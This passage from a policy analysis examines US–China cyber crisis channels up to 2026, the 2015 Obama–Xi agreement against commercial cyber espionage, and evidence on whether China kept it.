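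The Chinese answer also left a gap, which Lyu, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out in January 2019. The existing channels covered cybercrime, law enforcement and cooperation between emergency response teams, but Lyu noted that none included the militaries, so they were "far from sufficient" to head off a security crisis. She proposed using the defence telephone link, which the two navies had once used to discuss tensions in the South China Sea. The two sides could also brief each other on their cyber doctrines and invite each other to watch exercises. Think tanks could begin by working through crisis scenarios, much as CSIS and CICIR had done in 2011.

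### Official channels in 2025 and 2026

The two governments now have several channels they could use in a cyber crisis, but they are not known to have built any specifically for that purpose.

| Channel | Whom it connects | Latest documented step | Relevance to cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential telephone link | The two leaders | Announced in April 1998 | Usable for any subject |
| Defence telephone link | The two defence ministries | Agreed in February 2008 | Lyu proposed using it for cyber crises in 2019 |
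| Cybercrime email address | Police and homeland security officials | In use in January 2017 | Botnets, counterfeit sites and website flaws; current status unclear |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | The US Department of War (formerly Defense) and the PLA | Met on 2–3 November 2026 | Neither side's public summary mentions them |
| AI incident channel | The two governments | Agreed in September 2026 | Relevant if an AI model is involved |

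Military contacts have grown the most. In November 2025 the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, The Watch reported. Jiang's *China, US militaries maintain working-level contact* (2025) reports that the two militaries held their regular maritime communication meetings in Hawaii later that month. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

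The working group met in Washington five weeks later. It discussed additional channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry described this as the group's fourth meeting, in a statement carried by the Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The memorandum was still being negotiated in mid-November. Tserkovny (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, attributed the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration.

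Officials have also discussed cyber intrusions directly. SOFX's *China hints at role in US cyberattacks during secret meeting* describes half a day of talks at which American officials raised intrusions into ports, airports and water utilities. The US government blames these on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that it links to the Chinese government. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, did not admit to the intrusions but pointed to American support for Taiwan. His remark may have been a warning about what could happen in a war over the island, though it was vague enough for the Chinese government to disown.

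Volt Typhoon is a practical example of the threshold problem, because access to a water plant does no damage until someone uses it. Vish proposes that Washington declare a red line against any access to civilian systems that have no value for espionage, whatever the intruder intends. Officials would then not have to guess at motives, but they would still have to agree on which systems have no intelligence value. China would also presumably ask whether the rule applied to American hackers. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry, answering a question about American hacking allegations in October 2026, called for "equal-footed dialogue and consultation" on cybersecurity risks. The ministry did not propose a channel or a threshold.

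The talks on artificial intelligence that Trump and Xi agreed to hold in May 2026 overlap with this problem. Concern about AI had risen in both capitals after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as unprecedented. In June a Chinese expert quoted by China Daily (2026) proposed emergency channels for an AI-enabled attack on critical systems. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed at the September summit to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, with a dialogue planned for November.

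Analysts disagree about how much the channel should try to do. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers this more than the next phase of talks can deliver. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled partly on the militaries' maritime talks, which they think have lasted because the meetings are regular and narrow in scope. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should follow an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could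 still mistake a technical event for an attack.

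## Espionage and the 2015 Obama–Xi agreement

American officials divide cyber espionage by its purpose. Commercial espionage is hacking to steal trade secrets or other business information so that companies gain a competitive advantage. Political and military espionage is spying on governments and armed forces for state purposes. They condemn commercial espionage but expect every state, including the United States, to spy on other governments.

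The American position allows an intelligence agency to break into a private company to learn about a weapon, as long as the agency does not give the results to the company's competitors. According to Harold and colleagues, Washington began to state this condition after Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed the scale of American spying in 2013. They find it credible that the United States follows this condition, because giving stolen secrets to one company but not another would conflict with how it treats private business.

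The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) concludes that any ban on commercial espionage is "only about the end-user of the intelligence". That makes a ban hard to enforce, because investigators may establish that a design left a company's network but can rarely see who read it afterwards.

Dual-use technology makes it even harder to separate commercial espionage from national-security espionage. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) gives the example of stolen weapons technology, which helps an army and earns money for the factory that builds the weapon. Stolen medical or energy research may be worth most to companies but may also improve military medicine or make a country less dependent on imported fuel. Harold and colleagues think that China's reported theft of data on the F-35 fighter could count as national-security espionage, even though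 the hackers targeted Lockheed Martin, a private company.

China may also define national security more broadly. Chinese hackers broke into the New York Times after it reported on the wealth of Prime Minister Wen Jiabao's family. This was hardly commercial espionage, but a government that fears unrest over corruption could call it a security matter, while Americans would call it an attack on the press.

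The breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, became public in mid-2015 and tested whether Washington would apply its distinction when it was the victim. The hackers may have wanted the records to identify people to recruit or blackmail. Segal recalls that James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" and added that American spies would have taken the same opportunity. Clapper's remark was consistent with the American position, but the breach added to the anger in Washington over Chinese hacking in general.

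The dialogue made little visible progress on espionage. Lemos reported that the June 2012 round produced no agreement on limiting cyber espionage, and Segal told him that neither country was likely to make concessions. Over the nine rounds to February 2015, Chinese participants understood the American complaint about commercial espionage but refused to discuss whether it was legitimate in a world where countries routinely spied for national security.

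### From the indictment to the agreement

Washington had been slow to confront Beijing publicly, partly because it wanted Chinese help with the economic recovery, Iran and North Korea, according to Segal. This changed in February 2013, when the security company Mandiant traced attacks on 115 companies in the United States to the PLA's Unit 61398. Obama raised the issue with Xi at their summit in Sunnylands, California, that June, and the official Cyber Working Group first met on 8 July, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

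In December 2013, American officials also gave their Chinese counterparts a non-paper, an informal diplomatic document. CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement* says it discussed sanctions and indictments if matters did not improve.

In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking Westinghouse, SolarWorld, U.S. Steel, ATI, Alcoa and the United Steelworkers union. The material they allegedly took included design specifications for Westinghouse pipes, SolarWorld's costs and legal advice, and the union's emails about trade disputes. Harold and colleagues point out that all six victims were dealing with Chinese companies as partners or opponents, and that the charges contained few signs of stolen inventions. The hackers seem to have mainly wanted to know what the other side in a negotiation or lawsuit was thinking.

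The law behind the charges, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, does not distinguish between commercial and political espionage, so prosecutors could also have used it against officers who broke into the Pentagon's computers. The distinction was therefore a policy that Washington wanted other governments to accept. China's foreign ministry said the charges were "based on fabricated facts" and suspended the country's participation in the working group, according to the University of Washington's Jackson School of International Studies.

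In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that authorised sanctions on people and companies profiting from cyber theft. News reports that summer suggested he was ready to use it against Chinese state-owned enterprises and senior officials, just before Xi's state visit in September. Beijing then sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. Obama and Xi announced the resulting agreement in the White House Rose Garden on 25 September.

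### What the two governments promised

The central commitment in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) is that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the use of hacking to steal intellectual property, a term that here also covers trade secrets and companies' confidential data. It applies only to theft committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

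The last condition puts political and military espionage outside the agreement, so a second OPM breach would not have broken it. The commitment also does not cover hacking into a power station or water plant to prepare to damage it later, which the United States accuses Volt Typhoon of doing. Because of the word "knowingly", either government can also defend itself by saying that it did not know about a private hacker's work. The two governments set no penalty for breaking the agreement and no method for deciding whether one of them had broken it. Obama called the result a "common understanding", according to the transcript kept by The American Presidency Project.

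The two sides also promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and agreed to set up a group of senior experts on norms. The main new institution was a high-level dialogue on cybercrime, which would meet twice a year and whose tasks included reviewing how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests. Its Chinese members included the Ministry of Public Security and the MSS, so CICIR's parent ministry was part of the official talks.

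The Jamestown Foundation reported that the cybercrime dialogue met in December 2015 and June 2016. The experts' group met in May 2016 and, according to Segal, never met again.

Observers disagreed about how much of the agreement was new. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* found that the cyber provisions broke "no new policy ground" but created a framework for practical steps. Harold and colleagues called the agreement a distinct departure, because China had accepted a rule against most of the hacking that Washington objected to, while the United States took on no new restrictions. Both descriptions are defensible. Beijing had never admitted to commercial espionage or officially defended it, so it could promise to abstain without changing its declared policy. But Xi had now publicly endorsed a distinction that Chinese participants in the dialogue had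 refused to discuss.

China soon reached similar agreements with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Two months after the summit, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted nearly the same wording at Antalya, Turkey. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) considers this a landmark because the signatories included economic rivals as well as allies.

### Did the dialogue help?

The dialogue arguably helped prepare Beijing to agree by September 2015. American participants had explained their view of commercial espionage to Chinese officials years earlier, and CICIR could pass it on to the leadership. The think-tank talks also continued after the official ones had stopped.

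American participants certainly raised the subject early. Chinese officials attended the six rounds that had taken place by June 2012, nine months before the White House made commercial hacking a prominent public complaint. From 2013, however, Chinese leaders heard the same argument from Obama, his national security adviser and his treasury secretary, so it is very hard to separate any effect of the dialogue from that of ordinary diplomacy.

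No public document shows that CICIR passed the argument on or that anyone acted on it. By the time of the agreement, the Chinese government had little need for a think tank to explain what the United States wanted.

The claim that unofficial talks filled the gap left by official ones is only partly true:

| Date | Official relations | The dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Governments preparing the working group | Eighth round |
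| July 2013 | Working group first meets | No documented round |
| May 2014 | Indictment; China suspends the working group | No documented round |
| February 2015 | Working group still suspended | Ninth round |
| June 2015 | Strategic and Economic Dialogue discusses cyber issues | No documented round |
| September 2015 | Meng's negotiations; the agreement | No documented round |

The dialogue is known to have met only once between the indictment and the agreement. By June, the governments were also discussing cyber issues again, at their annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Glaser and Vitello (2015), in *US-China Relations*, describe the June meeting as an effort to prepare agreements for the summit.

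Little evidence suggests that the dialogue changed Beijing's mind. Positions had barely moved over the nine rounds, and the agreement surprised Harold and colleagues, who had taken part in the talks. American officials do not seem to have expected it much earlier either. According to The Diplomat, Washington did not propose a ban on commercial espionage for the UN experts' 2015 report, probably because it expected China and Russia to block the proposal.

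RAND's interviews in Beijing in May 2015 offer some evidence in the other direction. When the researchers explained why Washington considered commercial espionage worse than other spying, most of the Chinese experts did not dispute the distinction, and a couple seemed to agree with it. Only one, a high-level figure, flatly denied that China engaged in commercial espionage. Another high-level figure argued that spying for national security was the less desirable kind. Years of unofficial discussion may have made the American distinction familiar, but the experts also had little reason to defend commercial espionage when their government denied engaging in it.

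In the same interviews, Chinese experts insisted that the official talks could not resume while the PLA officers remained under indictment, but some suggested getting around this with a new forum under a different name, outside the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. In September the governments created a new cybercrime dialogue while the indictment remained in place. This is the best example of an idea from unofficial contacts that later appeared in the agreement. However, the RAND team heard it in its own interviews, not in a session of the CSIS–CICIR dialogue, and officials could easily have thought of it themselves.

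People close to the dialogue mostly credit other causes for the agreement. Segal attributes Beijing's decision to negotiate to the threat of sanctions before Xi's visit, and in the same testimony describes the CSIS–CICIR meetings without connecting them to the agreement. Harold and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which involves the dialogue. CSIS, which had more reason than most to claim credit for its own talks, defended a government strategy that "combined pressure and accommodation". Lewis (2021), in *Shaping the ground for bilateral cybersecurity negotiations*, argued that neither country then had much incentive to reach a new agreement, but that this might change if both saw greater risk in continued cyber conflict. If this also held in 2015, explaining the American position would have mattered less than making the status quo costly for China.

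The sanctions threat is the best-supported explanation. It was specific, it endangered a visit that Xi valued, and a senior Chinese envoy came to negotiate in response. The Council on Foreign Relations says only that the threat "seemed to have worked", and this caution is sensible because the Chinese leadership's deliberations remain secret. The threat of American sanctions also cannot fully explain why China made similar promises to Australia, Canada and Britain, though Beijing may have found those promises easier to make once it had accepted the rule.

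The indictment ended the official talks for more than a year, but it also showed that Washington could identify individual officers and would carry out a threat it had made five months earlier. That probably made the later talk of sanctions more believable.

The summit helps explain when the agreement was reached. Preparations for Xi's visit dominated US–China relations from May to August 2015, according to Glaser and Vitello, and both governments needed something to announce. But the deadline does not explain why China accepted the American definition of commercial espionage instead of making a vaguer promise to cooperate.

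China may also have given up something it no longer wanted. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing the PLA's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force. Segal thinks Beijing may have planned to move espionage from PLA hackers to more skilled operators in the MSS, leaving the army to prepare for war. China would then have earned diplomatic credit for a change already under way. Harold and colleagues suggest that stolen designs may have proved less useful than Beijing hoped, and that the leadership may have wanted more authority over freelance hackers who could turn against Chinese companies or the government.

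These explanations can all be partly right. The dialogue may still have saved negotiators time in September 2015, because some Chinese officials had already heard the American distinction in detail. This is a guess, and the contribution would have been modest.

### Whether China kept the promise

Early signs were mixed. Brookings reported that soon after the summit China arrested several hackers, identified by American officials, for stealing commercial secrets on behalf of state-run companies. But in October 2015 a security company said that Chinese hackers were still trying to break into American businesses.

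The best-known figures come from the security company FireEye, which in June 2016 published a count of network break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked. Segal writes that the count fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016, a drop of more than 80 percent. The Jackson School of International Studies, describing the same report, also gives a final figure of fewer than ten, but a starting figure of nearly 40 cases a month.

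FireEye could count only break-ins that it detected and could link to groups it already knew. Its figures also do not show why the hackers wanted the information, which determines whether a break-in violated the agreement. Segal adds that the decline seems to have begun before September 2015, so the agreement cannot have caused all of it.

A fall in detected break-ins could have three explanations. China may have ordered less commercial spying. Its hackers may have become harder to detect, since American complaints had given them good reason to hide their work better. According to a report that Harold and colleagues cite, Xi had called for better tradecraft after Obama confronted him in 2013. Or the hackers may have changed targets, for instance by focusing on fewer but more valuable companies or on government networks.

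In July 2021 the United States indicted four MSS hackers over an espionage campaign that it said ran from 2011 to 2018, including the years when few intrusions were counted. This suggests that the spying had not stopped in those years. Another campaign, Cloud Hopper, targeted companies such as IBM and Hewlett Packard that manage computer systems for other businesses. Breaking into one such company can give hackers access to many of its customers, so the number of break-ins may fall while the amount of stolen information rises.

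Lewis took a favourable view of the agreement for several years. In July 2018 he said, "Most people think it's holding" (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). Mitchell reported that the agreement had largely worked as intended but might not survive the US–China trade war. Segal told Congress's China commission in February 2022 that Chinese commercial espionage had clearly returned by 2018, with hackers targeting aerospace, semiconductor and information technology companies.

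The two men may have been watching different organisations. Lewis told Mitchell that the sign of a broken agreement would come from the PLA. If commercial spying had moved to the MSS, the PLA could have stayed fairly quiet while the spying continued. The New York Times reported in 2016 that Unit 61398 seemed largely out of business and that its hackers had dispersed to other military, private and intelligence units. In December 2018, five months after Lewis's remark, American prosecutors charged two suspects over Cloud Hopper and said they had worked with the MSS's Tianjin bureau.

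Segal offers two explanations for the return. The first is that Beijing "always intended to continue commercial espionage" and used the pause to make it harder to detect. The second is that China did reduce its spying but saw little reason to keep holding back once the Trump administration imposed tariffs, restricted Chinese investment and blocked sales of sensitive technology. Lewis's warning about the trade war fits the second explanation. The long MSS campaign in the 2021 indictment favours the first, though one campaign cannot show how much spying China did overall.

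The agreement's distinction between kinds of espionage also matters in later hacking cases. Segal considers the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange email servers, which the United States attributed to the MSS, to be political espionage because the early targets seem to have included think tanks. The hackers then scanned almost the entire internet for servers that still lacked Microsoft's fix. The White House called China's conduct irresponsible, but in Segal's view the attack did not breach the 2015 agreement.
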